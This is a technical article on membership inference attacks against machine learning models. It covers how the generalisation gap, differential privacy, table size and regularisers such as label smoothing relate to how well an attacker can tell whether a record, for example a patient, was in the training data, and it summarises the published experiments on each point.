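When a model barely overfits, each 1% by which its typical error on new data exceeds its typical error on training data adds about half a percentage point to the attack's advantage. This approximation is good when the ratio of the two errors, r, is 1.1, where it gives 4.8 points instead of 4.6. It is poor at r = 2, where it gives 48 instead of 32.

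Under these assumptions, an attacker who knows only σ_train and uses it as the cut-off loses little advantage compared with one who also knows the error on new data. The advantage is then erf(1/√2) − erf(1/(r√2)), which is 30 points at r = 2 and 4.6 points at r = 1.1, where the two attackers' advantages are equal to one decimal place. Keeping the error on new data secret would therefore do little to protect the patients.

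### More rows, smaller advantage

How large r is in practice depends on the model and the amount of data. For ordinary linear regression there is an exact answer, if the true relationship is linear and the attributes themselves follow bell curves. With n rows, d fitted coefficients and noise of variance σ², Patil and colleagues' formulas give

average training loss = σ² · (1 − d/n)
average loss on new records = σ² · (1 + d/(n − d − 1))

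The noise moves these two losses in opposite directions. The square root of their ratio is r. Because σ² cancels in the ratio, noisier outcomes do not make the attack easier or harder. The table below applies the bell-curve formula to a model with ten coefficients. The advantages are approximate because errors on different records do not all have the same standard deviation.

| Rows | Training loss ÷ σ² | Loss on new records ÷ σ² | r | Advantage |
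|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.67 | 1.53 | 1.51 | about 20 points |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.11 | about 5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 1.010 | 1.010 | about 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 1.001 | about 0.05 points |

Beyond the smallest tables, ten times as many rows means roughly a tenth of the advantage. Dorseuil and colleagues find the same rate for individual records. To a first approximation, a record's own expected loss gap is

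2 · (distance from the true pattern)² · (unusualness of its attributes) / (n − d)

A patient's unusualness is the squared distance from the average patient, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the columns. Adding rows shrinks the gap for every record, but at any given n the gap is larger for patients who are both unusual and hard to predict.

The small advantages in the table are also hard to measure. The advantage at 100 rows is 5 points, but chance alone can produce one of about 8 points in a test with 100 members and 100 non-members.

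All these regression figures, including the zero at r = 1, depend on the bell-curve assumption. Two bell curves with the same centre and standard deviation are identical, so no threshold gives the attacker an advantage. If the errors have other shapes, their cumulative curves can differ between members and new records even when the standard deviation, and so the average squared loss, is the same. Some threshold may then still give an advantage.

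## Must the advantage vanish when a model generalises well?

The answer depends on the attack. An attacker who sees only whether each prediction is right has no advantage if the model is equally accurate on members and new records. A loss attack can have a large advantage even when members and new records have the same average loss. A small gap in accuracy or average loss does not limit the advantage of the best possible attack.

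"Generalises well" sometimes means only that a model makes small errors on new records. Such a model can still have a gap if its errors on the training data are smaller still. *Parameters or Privacy* studies linear regression with more coefficients than training records. These models can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new records well, but the paper proves that, for normally distributed data, they become easier to attack as the number of coefficients grows. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) reports a similar trade-off, in which models with more parameters did better on new records but were easier to attack. With enough regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), a larger model could be harder to attack than a smaller one that performed equally well. In the linear regression models, however, stronger regularisation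 made attacks easier, so a penalty is not a dependable defence.

### No accuracy gap, no advantage for the correctness rule

An attacker who sees only whether each prediction is right can gain no more than the accuracy gap, so a gap of zero means an advantage of zero. This holds for the true gap, which a tester can only estimate. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, its accuracy on 200 test patients will typically be about 1.5 points higher or lower, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 2 or 3 points. The result also assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about the patient. A classifier could be more accurate on members than on new patients among women and less accurate among men, and the two gaps could cancel out. An attacker who knows each patient's sex could then use both gaps.

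### Equal average losses can hide different losses

Suppose every member has a loss of 0.5, while new records have a loss of either 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average loss is 0.5 in both groups, so the loss gap is zero. An attacker who flags every record with a loss of at most 0.6 correctly flags all the members and wrongly flags half the new records, an advantage of 50 percentage points.

The loss gap is the advantage added up over all thresholds. For thresholds between 0 and 0.5, the attack flags half the new records and no members, so its advantage is −50 points. Between 0.5 and 1, its advantage is +50 points. These cancel, so the loss gap is zero.

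The loss attack fails at every threshold only if the cumulative loss curves for members and new records coincide everywhere. The best advantage of any single threshold is the largest vertical distance between the curves, which is 50 points in this example. An attacker who uses two thresholds can reach an advantage of 100 points by flagging only the records with a loss between 0.4 and 0.6, which include every member and no new record.

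The example is contrived, but a milder version can easily occur in regression. Suppose a model's errors on new patients follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 days. Its errors on training patients have the same standard deviation but follow a double exponential curve, which has a taller peak and longer tails. The average squared loss is 4 in both groups. An attacker who flags every patient with an error of at most 1 day flags 50.7% of training patients and 38.3% of new patients, an advantage of about 12 points. Yeom and colleagues found a similar peak in real training errors.

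Even identical loss curves protect only against attacks that use the loss alone. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the true class a probability of 0.6 for every patient. For members, it splits the remaining 0.4 equally between the other two classes, and for new patients it gives all of it to one of them. The loss is 0.51 for everyone, so it does not help an attacker. Modified entropy is 0.29 for members and 0.41 for new patients, so it separates the two groups perfectly.

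### A training algorithm that hides a signal

Yeom and colleagues proved that a model can have almost no gap and still reveal nearly every member. They start with an ordinary training algorithm that does not overfit and alter it as follows:

1. The altered algorithm and the attacker share k keys. Each key turns any record's attributes into a decoy, a meaningless set of attributes, and assigns the decoy a random-looking answer.
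2. The algorithm trains a model as usual and adds a lookup rule. If someone queries the decoy of a training record, the model returns the assigned answer. For any other query, it returns its ordinary prediction.
3. To find out whether a patient is a member, the attacker computes the patient's k decoys, queries the model on each and answers "member" if all k answers match.

The attacker's advantage is

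advantage = 1 − μ − 2^(−mk)

Here μ is the chance that a fresh record from the population is already in the training set, and m is the number of bits in an answer. The last term is the chance that the model's ordinary predictions match all k answers by luck. For a yes/no model, m is 1, so with ten keys this chance is one in 1,024.

The alteration adds at most k·n·B·2^(−d) + μ to the loss gap, where n is the number of training records, B is the maximum loss and d is the number of bits in a record's attributes. With k = 10 keys, 10,000 rows, B = 1 and 100 yes/no columns, the first term is about 10^(−25). With only 20 such columns, it is about 0.095, because a decoy is much more likely to match a real patient's attributes. The theorem therefore guarantees less for narrow tables. It also assumes that the attributes determine the answer, which is false if two patients with the same attributes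 have different outcomes.

Yeom and colleagues tested a more practical version on image classifiers. Instead of adding a lookup rule, they made three decoys of every training image, gave them random-looking labels and trained a neural network on the originals and decoys together. The smallest networks could not store the extra information, but the advantage rose quickly with size. Sufficiently large networks gave the attacker an advantage of at least 98 points on all three datasets:

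| Dataset | Accuracy gap of the larger networks | Accuracy lost through the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | below 2 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 52 points | 4.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | at least 80 points | 3.1 points |

The gap did not visibly affect the attack. The same researchers' loss attack had an advantage of only about 2 points on ordinary MNIST models.

The theorem and the experiment show that a model with a small generalisation gap can still leak severely. They do not show that honest training causes such leaks, because in both cases someone deliberately added the signal that the attack uses. Yeom and colleagues have in mind a malicious software library or cloud service that trains models on other people's data. Metric-based attacks would be a poor way to catch it, because they query the patient's real record, and the theorem's altered model gives its ordinary prediction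 for that record. They would do no better than against an unaltered model. Honest training can still expose people if the model memorises a few unusual records while the average gap stays small.

### What limits every attack

An attack flags some pairs of record and model. Its TPR is the probability that it flags a random member paired with the model trained on it, and its FPR is the probability that it flags a fresh record paired with that model. The advantage of the best possible attack is the largest difference between these two probabilities that any choice of pairs to flag can give. This is the total variation distance between the distributions of member pairs and fresh-record pairs.

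*Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker's greatest possible advantage equals the total variation distance between members and non-members in whatever information the attacker uses, whether that is the loss, all the probabilities or the model's internal parameters. In the example with losses of 0, 0.5 and 1, this distance is 100 points for the loss, although no threshold on the loss gives an advantage above 50. Anyone who has the probabilities and the true class can compute the loss, so the distance for the probabilities is at least as large as for the loss. The distance for the whole model is at least as large as for the probabilities.

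Generalising well limits every attack if it is defined strictly enough. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term distributional generalisation for a property of training algorithms. It requires that the average of any function of a record and a model, with values between 0 and 1, be within δ on the training data of its average on new records. This is equivalent to a total variation distance of at most δ, so no attack can have an advantage above δ. The ordinary loss gap compares the averages of only one such function, the loss.

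This limit makes sense only for a training procedure, averaged over all the training sets it might have received. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that the best attack on one particular training set is always perfect, because the possible attacks include one that already contains the list of members.

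### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy lets a developer set a limit in advance. Changing one training record can raise the probability of any set of possible models to at most e^ε times what it was, plus a second parameter δ, which is usually tiny.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, turn this into a limit on the advantage. Applying the definition to the models for which the attack answers "member", and then to those for which it answers "non-member", gives

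TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ
1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This improved on two earlier limits. Yeom and colleagues had proved e^ε − 1, and *That which we call private* (2019) gave 1 − e^(−ε) for δ = 0. The table compares all three at δ = 0.

| ε | Yeom and colleagues | *That which we call private* | Humphries and colleagues |
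|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 points | 9.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.5 | 64.9 points | 39.3 points | 24.5 points |
| 1 | no limit | 63.2 points | 46.2 points |
| 2 | no limit | 86.5 points | 76.2 points |
| 10 | no limit | above 99.9 points | above 99.9 points |

At ε = 1, the 2018 formula gives an upper limit of 172 points, but an advantage can never exceed 100. The formula stops being useful once ε passes ln 2, about 0.69.

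The first inequality also limits attacks that try to identify a few members with high confidence. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the TPR can be at most 2.7 times the FPR, so an attack with an FPR of 0.1% finds at most 0.27% of the members. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* shows that, at a prior of 50%, the attacker's certainty that somebody is a member can be at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is a precision of 73% at ε = 1. At a prior of 10%, the same ratio of TPR to FPR limits precision to 23%.

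*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the tighter limit on the advantage cannot be improved in general, because in some cases an attacker reaches it. But the limit holds even for an attacker who sees or chooses the whole training set and only has to work out which of two candidate records the algorithm used. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) similarly points out that definitions of this kind implicitly assume that the attacker knows every training record but one. An ordinary outsider knows far less and may do much worse than the limit. A large ε therefore means only that the guarantee no longer rules out a leak, not that the model leaks.

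These limits also hold only if members and non-members are drawn independently from the same population. Humphries and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the patients of one hospital, with non-members from the city's other hospitals. Changing one record barely affects the model, but the model still reveals what that hospital's patients are like through all the other records. In the worst case, the protection weakens from e^ε to e^(nε), where n is the number of rows, which makes it worthless for any realistic n.

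To test this, the researchers sorted the Adult census records into two clusters, drew 10,000 members from one and 10,000 non-members from the other, and trained neural networks with differential privacy. Ordinary attacks did far better than when the clusters were mixed and split at random, and dependent data could produce perfect membership inference despite the private training. These results overstate how much the model reveals about one person, since an attack that detects the cluster would also flag people from it who were not in the training data. Such an attack can still do harm if belonging to the group is itself secret, as with the cancer patients in DARE UK's example.

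### Table size, number of columns and the best possible attack

Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida calculate how large the best advantage can be for particular kinds of data and training procedure. They assume that the training records are drawn independently from one population, and that the procedure ignores the order of the records and produces the same result if every record appears twice. Any procedure that minimises the average training loss meets these two conditions on the procedure. Their attacker may know the population, the procedure and the model's parameters, and so may know much more than someone running a metric-based attack.

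For regression models that overfit completely, the best advantage approaches 100 points. If training brings the loss on every training record almost to zero, an attacker can flag just the records whose loss is below a tiny threshold. When the outcome is continuous, the model will almost never predict a new record that accurately. Linear regression with more columns than rows fits its training data exactly, so the advantage is 100 points.

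In one simulation, after 2,500 rounds of training, a neural network had a loss below 0.000001 on every training record but on almost no new records. But that threshold separated the two groups only after about 2,000 rounds, and an outsider would not usually know how long training had lasted.

This attack works on honestly trained models, whatever the size of their errors on new records. Suppose a model predicts the length of stay exactly for training patients and to within a few minutes for new patients. Its gap is tiny when measured in days, but it exposes everyone in its training data. The result does not extend to classifiers in general, where many new records can also have a loss close to zero. Aubinais and colleagues could prove a comparable result for only one narrow type of classifier.

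More rows lower the limit. For procedures that compute their parameters from averages over the training data, such as linear regression with more rows than columns,

best advantage ≤ c/√n + √d/(2n)

where d is the number of averages involved and c depends on the population. Ten times as many rows reduce the main term to about a third. The loss attack on linear regression fell faster, to roughly a tenth. The limit therefore leaves room for attacks that beat the loss attack on large tables, although it does not prove that any exist. Since c is usually unknown, the formula gives a rate and not a figure that a tester could report.

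Tables in which every column has a fixed set of values allow an actual figure. If p(k) is the probability of the k-th possible row, then for any procedure that meets the assumptions,

best advantage ≤ C / (2√n), with C = Σ √(p(k) · (1 − p(k)))

C measures how diverse the population is. For a given number of possible rows, C is largest when every row is equally likely. The next table shows that case for yes/no columns, counting the outcome as a column.

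| Yes/no columns | Possible rows | C | Limit with 10,000 training rows | Training rows needed for a limit of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5.6 | 2.8 points | 775 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 16 points | about 25,600 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 181 | 91 points | about 819,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | no limit | about 26 million |

Values in real columns are unevenly distributed and correlated across columns, so a real table has a smaller C than this. But the limit still soon becomes useless as columns are added, and a table with a truly continuous column has no such limit.

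The formula describes the most revealing procedure, one whose output lets the attacker work out how often each possible row occurred in the training data. Aubinais and colleagues show that the best advantage against it is also at least 0.29 · C/√n if n exceeds 1/p(k) for every possible row, so with ten columns and 10,000 rows it is between 9 and 16 points. Most procedures reveal less. For example, if a hospital published only whether at least one patient in its data had diabetes, the best advantage would shrink exponentially as the number of patients grew.

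Merging values lowers C but can reduce accuracy. Aubinais and colleagues grouped MNIST images in three ways, from coarse to fine, and trained classifiers on 1,000 images. The coarsest grouping limited every attack to an advantage of 7 points but lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.3%. The finest allowed an advantage of up to 15 points and kept accuracy at 98.6%. For a table of patients, the equivalent would be to replace exact ages with age bands before training.

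## How closely does attack success follow the generalisation gap in experiments?

An attacker always has some success against an overfitted classifier, because the correctness rule has an advantage equal to the accuracy gap. To measure how much better other attacks do, researchers train models that overfit to different degrees, attack each one and compare the results. Attack success generally rises with the gap, but two models with the same gap can differ tenfold or more in how many members an attacker can identify with few false positives.

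### The first experiments

Yeom and colleagues tested their bell-curve formula for regression on three tables. The first held 4,819 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, with eight attributes such as age, weight and two genes, and the models predicted each patient's weekly dose. The second held 120 samples of rat eye tissue with 200 gene-expression columns. The third held 2,416 Netflix users and 17,769 yes/no columns, one for each film a user might have rated, and the models predicted the user's rating of a *Dragon Ball Z* film.

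The researchers fitted decision trees and ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They controlled overfitting through the penalty and the structure of the models. For each setting, they trained a model on a random 75% of the rows and attacked it, then averaged the results over 100 repetitions. When the attacker knew the typical error on both training data and new data, the measured advantage agreed with the formula.

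This is the most favourable case for predicting attack success from the gap, because the attack uses only the size of the model's error, and the ratio of the two typical errors describes almost everything about that size. The agreement is little evidence about attacks that use more of the output.

The same researchers then attacked neural networks that classify images, using the average training loss as the threshold. They reported precision and TPR. Half of the records were members, so these convert to

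advantage = TPR · (2 · precision − 1) / precision

The TPR was above 99% in every case. The table compares their attack with the shadow-model attack by Shokri and colleagues.

| Dataset | Precision, loss attack | Advantage, loss attack | Precision, shadow-model attack | Advantage, shadow-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | about 2 points | 0.517 | about 7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | about 55 points | 0.72–0.74 | about 60–65 points |
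| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | about 85 points | above 0.99 | above 98 points |

MNIST is the easiest of the three tasks and CIFAR-100 the hardest, so models overfit least on MNIST and most on CIFAR-100. The success of both attacks increases in the same order. But the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the number of classes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the generalisation gap.

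Shokri and colleagues had found a similar pattern. In *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023) contrast two of Shokri and colleagues' results. The attack's success rate was 93.5% against an overfitted model that was right on 65% of new records, and 51.7% against a model that was right on more than 90%. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos call both figures accuracies, but 51.7% is also the precision in the MNIST row above.

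Another of Shokri and colleagues' results is harder to attribute to the data. They uploaded tables of 10,000 shopping records to Google's and Amazon's machine learning services and trained models with the default settings. The attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, or advantages of 88 and 48 points. They concluded that overfitting is a common reason for leaks, but that the type and structure of the model also matter.

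These experiments are now historical. They measured average success, and stronger attacks have appeared since.

### When a larger gap goes with a weaker attack

Model size can affect both the gap and the attack, so the correlation between them can mislead. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, trained two types of neural network in several sizes on CIFAR-10 and ran the shadow-model attack on each. A larger accuracy gap went with a more accurate attack across all the networks, but with a less accurate attack within each type.

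Attack success can rise with the gap across all networks yet fall with it among networks of the same size. Suppose two small networks have gaps of 10 and 14 points, and the attack is right 60% and 58% of the time. Two large networks have gaps of 30 and 34 points, and the attack is right 72% and 70% of the time. A line fitted to all four points slopes upwards, but because the attack gets worse with the gap within each pair, something else about the large networks must make them easier to attack.

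Baluta and colleagues estimated how much of the relationship remains after controlling for model size. In one set of networks, the attack's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.97 as the accuracy gap went from 0.7 to 91.4 points. They then grouped the networks by number of parameters, compared networks with different gaps within each group, and averaged the differences. This reduced the estimated effect from 0.47 to 0.30, so model size accounted for about a third of the apparent effect.

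Two networks in the same data had similar generalisation gaps but different attack success. The gap was 10.2 points for a network with about 102,000 parameters and 10.9 points for one with 9.8 million. The attack was right 63.2% of the time on the smaller network and 56.7% on the larger, which correspond to advantages of 26 and 13 points.

Holding the generalisation gap constant can understate the effect of model size on attack success, because larger models leak partly by overfitting more. The estimated effect was 0.36, but only 0.08 when the gap was also held constant.

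The full study covered six attacks and nine explanations that earlier researchers had proposed, each tested with two loss functions. It refuted 7 of the resulting 18 hypotheses, and the causes that mattered differed between attacks. Bias and variance affected both the gap and the attacks. Bias is how far a model's predictions are from the truth on average over many possible training sets, and variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. A high-variance model depends heavily on which records it was trained on, which plausibly makes it both overfit and leak.

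The resulting causal models had a predictive power of 0.90 on experiments not used to build them and did better than single-cause explanations in 17 of 24 comparisons. But their estimates depend on which causes the analyst assumes. In one example, the right way to estimate an effect on attack accuracy depended on whether the separation between members and non-members influences the attack. If it does, the analyst should hold it constant, which gave an estimate of 0.12. If it does not, holding it constant is a mistake and gave 0.68. The study also explains only average accuracy.

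### A thousand models with the same architecture

Rahmani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with the same architecture, ResNet-18, so that model size did not vary. They trained each one on 30,000 photographs from the CIFAR collections and kept the training and test sets the same throughout. They attacked the models with LiRA, which tests each record against models trained with and without it, and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, where random guessing would find 0.1% of members.

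They first varied data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. They used cropping, mirroring, erasing a patch ("cutout") and a ready-made set of alterations called CIFAR-Policy. The table lists seven of their ten models.

| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Gap | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.6% | 23.5 points | 19.56% |
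| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.5% | 22.7 points | 9.95% |
| Cutout and mirroring | 98.9% | 81.4% | 17.5 points | 4.61% |
| Mirroring | 98.8% | 72.6% | 26.2 points | 4.52% |
| CIFAR-Policy | 99.4% | 80.8% | 18.7 points | 2.91% |
| Cropping | 95.8% | 84.3% | 11.5 points | 0.73% |
| All techniques | 94.9% | 89.2% | 5.8 points | 0.18% |

Using all the techniques together cut the attack's true positive rate about a hundredfold and made the model more accurate. Mirroring was the exception to the trend. It gave the largest generalisation gap, but the attack found less than a quarter as many members as it did without augmentation.

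TPR may have fallen partly because the attack was weaker, rather than because the model leaked less. LiRA works best when the attacker's models resemble the target. Using the same augmentation as the target made the attack up to five times better against the model trained with CIFAR-Policy, but copying the training recipe made it worse against the model trained with all techniques. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that so many random alterations prevent an attacker from reproducing the images used to train the target. That would protect people against LiRA, but it might hinder a different attack less. Image augmentations such as mirroring also have no direct equivalent for tables.

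Early stopping, or ending training before the model fully fits its training data, transfers more easily to tabular data. The researchers saved one model at six points during training and attacked each version.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Gap | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 points | 0.10% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 points | 0.16% |
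| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 points | 4.60% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 points | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 points | 14.63% |
| 6 (latest) | 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 points | 18.28% |

Stopping training at the second checkpoint would have protected members, because the attack identified almost none of them there, but the model was 8.5 points less accurate on new images than at the end of training.

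From the fourth checkpoint to the sixth, the accuracy gap fell slightly while the TPR more than doubled. The model was still fitting its last few difficult training images, and these may be the records LiRA can identify most confidently. The gap did not grow because accuracy on new images was rising too.

At the second checkpoint, the correctness rule has an advantage of 17.7 points, but LiRA identifies only 0.16% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The model trained with cutout and mirroring has nearly the same gap, 17.5 points, but LiRA's true positive rate is 29 times as high.

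Across all 1,000 models, the TPR rose clearly with the accuracy gap. However, the TPR differed by up to ten times between models with the same gap, and by up to 100 times between models with the same accuracy on new images. Among models with the same gap, the more accurate ones tended to be more vulnerable to attack. The loss gap gave a smoother trend than the accuracy gap, but its scale depends on the loss function, so it is a poor way to compare models trained with different loss functions.

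These results conflict with those of Carlini and colleagues, who found that models with similar gaps could differ 100-fold in vulnerability and that more accurate models were more vulnerable. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the models in the earlier study did not all share the same training and test sets, so some models' records were easier to attack than others'. If so, the gap is a better guide when comparing versions of a model on one dataset than when comparing models trained on different data.

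### Regularisers that improve accuracy and expose members

A regulariser is a change to training meant to reduce overfitting. It can narrow the generalisation gap without protecting privacy, so attack success does not depend on the gap alone. Label smoothing is the best-known example. Normally the model learns to give the true class a probability of 1 and all other classes 0. With label smoothing it learns a softer target, such as 0.8 for the true class and 0.1 for each of two others.

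Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested eight regularisers on three image datasets with two attacks. The first was the loss attack, with the average training loss as its threshold. In the second, the attacker trained a classifier on all the model's output probabilities for some records whose membership was known. The table shows CIFAR-100 results calculated from the baseline figures and relative changes they reported.

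| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Advantage, loss attack | Advantage, attack on all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 57.3% | 69 points | 50 points |
| Label smoothing | 60.7% | 47 points | 79 points |
| Distillation | 59.1% | 43 points | 62 points |
| Weight decay | 55.9% | 56 points | 63 points |
| Random cropping | 59.2% | 52 points | 40 points |
| Early stopping (10 of 30 rounds) | 51.4% | 46 points | 34 points |

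Label smoothing, distillation (training a second model on the softened outputs of a first) and weight decay (penalising large weights) all lowered the advantage of the loss attack but raised that of the attack that uses all the probabilities. A developer who ran only the loss attack would have concluded that label smoothing had cut the leak by a third. But label smoothing had made the other attack much more successful than before, and more successful than the loss attack had ever been. It helped that attack most where it reduced the generalisation gap most.

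Kaya and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the smoothed targets. It would learn to spread the leftover probability evenly over the wrong classes for training records, but spread it less evenly for new records, because some wrong classes resemble the right one more than others do. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) found that label smoothing made the best attacks more accurate on almost all of six datasets, and gives the same explanation. The invented patients in the earlier three-class example also differed in how evenly this probability was spread, which is why they had different modified entropy despite having the same loss.

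A yes/no model has only one wrong class, so it cannot spread leftover probability across several. Smoothing could still expose its members in another way, because a model trained without it is often overconfident on new records too, which makes them look like members. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) reports that smoothing reduced some of this overlap. The scores for the three sets of images it compared all peaked near 1 before smoothing, which separated them clearly. On two architectures, accuracy on new images rose with smoothing, as did the precision of all three attacks tested.

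The effect also appears in tabular data. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), label smoothing raised accuracy by 2.4% on average over the datasets where it helped. On the Texas100 hospital records, it also raised the share of members the attack found from 3.87% to 5.61%.

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos reached the more reassuring conclusion that attack success depends on the generalisation gap rather than on the regulariser or the model's accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights) and with different strengths of dropout and of two penalties on large weights. Their attacker knew the membership of many records but not the true classes. Most models had gaps of only a few points, and the attack stayed close to 50% accuracy, with a maximum of about 54.5%. This was true even of heavily penalised models that classified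 badly, such as one that was right on 38.5% of training images and 35.2% of new ones.

This does not contradict the results on label smoothing, which they did not test. They also define a well-generalised model loosely, allowing a gap of almost 15 points. One of their networks, VGG-11, correctly classified every training image and 92.4% of new ones. Their attacks on it were right 53.6% of the time on average when the attacker knew no memberships, and 55.4% when the attacker knew some. The correctness rule, which needs the true class but no training, would have been right 53.8% of the time.

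Members and non-members can still differ when an attack fails. Kaya and colleagues took each image on which a model was not already confident, altered it gradually until its loss fell below the median training loss, and measured the size of the change. Training images needed smaller changes than new ones. On CIFAR-10, strong distillation reduced the loss attack's advantage to about 5 points, but the average change needed was still 22% smaller for training images. The measurement requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers did not turn it into an attack, but it shows a remaining difference that a future attack could use. With differential privacy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the difference remained large at ε between 2 and 200, even though the loss attack's advantage was only about 1 point. The difference shrank only when ε fell below 2.

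### How much of the variation the gap explains

For attacks that use only correctness or the size of the error, the generalisation gap explains nearly all the variation in success, as the theory predicts and the early regression experiments confirm. For LiRA at a low FPR, a rough estimate comes from fitting a straight line to the ten augmentation models and six checkpoints in the tables from Rahmani and colleagues, with the TPR on a logarithmic scale. The accuracy gap explains about three quarters of the variation in this fit, but the line's predictions are still typically wrong by a factor of 2.5. The gap would probably explain less in a more varied collection, because all sixteen models have the same architecture and six are versions of one model.

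In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared attacks across many datasets, architectures and training methods. Each attack's success depended strongly on what the attacker knew and on whether the researchers measured average accuracy or success at a low error rate. A correlation between the generalisation gap and one attack's accuracy therefore need not hold for another attack or measure.

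The shape of the loss distribution can be more informative about attack success than the average loss. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict LiRA's success with little compute, using only the losses on training and test data. Most records have a low loss whether or not they are members. The two groups differ mainly among high-loss records, which include many non-members and few members. Few members have a high loss because training sharply lowered the loss of the difficult ones, and LiRA identifies these records most easily.

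Dodd and colleagues therefore set the loss threshold so high that almost every member falls below it, and measure the share of non-members above it. Across ten image architectures and four datasets, this share predicted LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with a typical error of 3.6 points. The prediction worked best when training strongly affected individual difficult records. For language models of five sizes, whose losses on members and non-members were distributed more symmetrically, the AUC of the loss attack was a better predictor, with a typical error of 1.8 points.

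An error of 3.6 points is small compared with the 19.56% of members that LiRA found for the model without augmentation in the table above, but it is twenty times the TPR of the model trained with all techniques. This method can therefore identify models that leak badly, but it cannot distinguish a nearly safe model from one that exposes 2% of its members.

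## Which records can still be identified when the average advantage is near zero?

The records most at risk are those for which a model's output changes a lot once it has trained on them, usually because they are unusual. A model can expose a few such records while the average advantage stays close to zero. Suppose an attacker can identify ten of 10,000 training patients with certainty and can only guess about the rest. If the attacker flags only those ten, everyone flagged is a member, whatever the prior probability of membership. The TPR is 0.1%, the FPR is zero and the advantage is 0.1 points. In a test with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, chance alone produces an apparent advantage of almost 1 point, so a tester would not notice the ten patients.

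### Records with few neighbours

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, looked for such records in neural networks with an accuracy gap of about one point or less. They used the MNIST digits, the Adult census table and a small table of cell measurements from breast lumps. Instead of attacking every record, they first picked out the ones most likely to leave a trace:

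1. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of their own records, which come from the same population as the training data.
2. They run a record through every reference model and collect the raw class scores that each network computes just before it produces probabilities. Together, these scores form a profile of the record.
3. Two records count as neighbours if their profiles are similar enough.
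4. The attacker counts the record's neighbours among their own data and estimates how many the target's training set contains. They attack the record only if that estimate is below 0.1.

If two patients are nearly identical, the model behaves much the same whichever of them it trained on, so an attacker cannot tell which one was in the training data. A record without neighbours lacks this protection. Long and colleagues compared profiles instead of raw attributes because a model may give an unusual attribute little weight. A single-out, a record whose combination of identifying attributes occurs only once in the data, is therefore not automatically exposed.

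For each selected record, the attacker then compares the target model's loss with the losses of the reference models, none of which trained on that record. If the target's loss is lower than about 99% of the reference losses, the attacker answers "member". Long and colleagues tested this on 100 target models per dataset, and each selected record was in the training data of exactly 50 of them.

| Data | Records selected | Cases with the record in training | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged (same number of cases without the record) |
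|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 20,000 | 800 | 591 (74%) | 42 |
| Adult | 13 of 20,000 | 650 | 34 (5%) | 12 |
| Breast lumps | 5 of 200 | 250 | 8 (3%) | 1 |

The attack's precision on MNIST is 93%, but with the same TPR and FPR it would fall to 61% if only 10% of the candidate records were members. Each training set held 10,000 images, including on average eight of the sixteen selected ones. The attack found about six of those eight, which adds only 0.06 percentage points to the average advantage. With a much stricter cut-off, it still found the images in 195 of the 800 cases, with no false alarms.

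The attack did much worse on the two tables. On Adult, it usually missed even the people it had selected, and a quarter of its positive answers were wrong.

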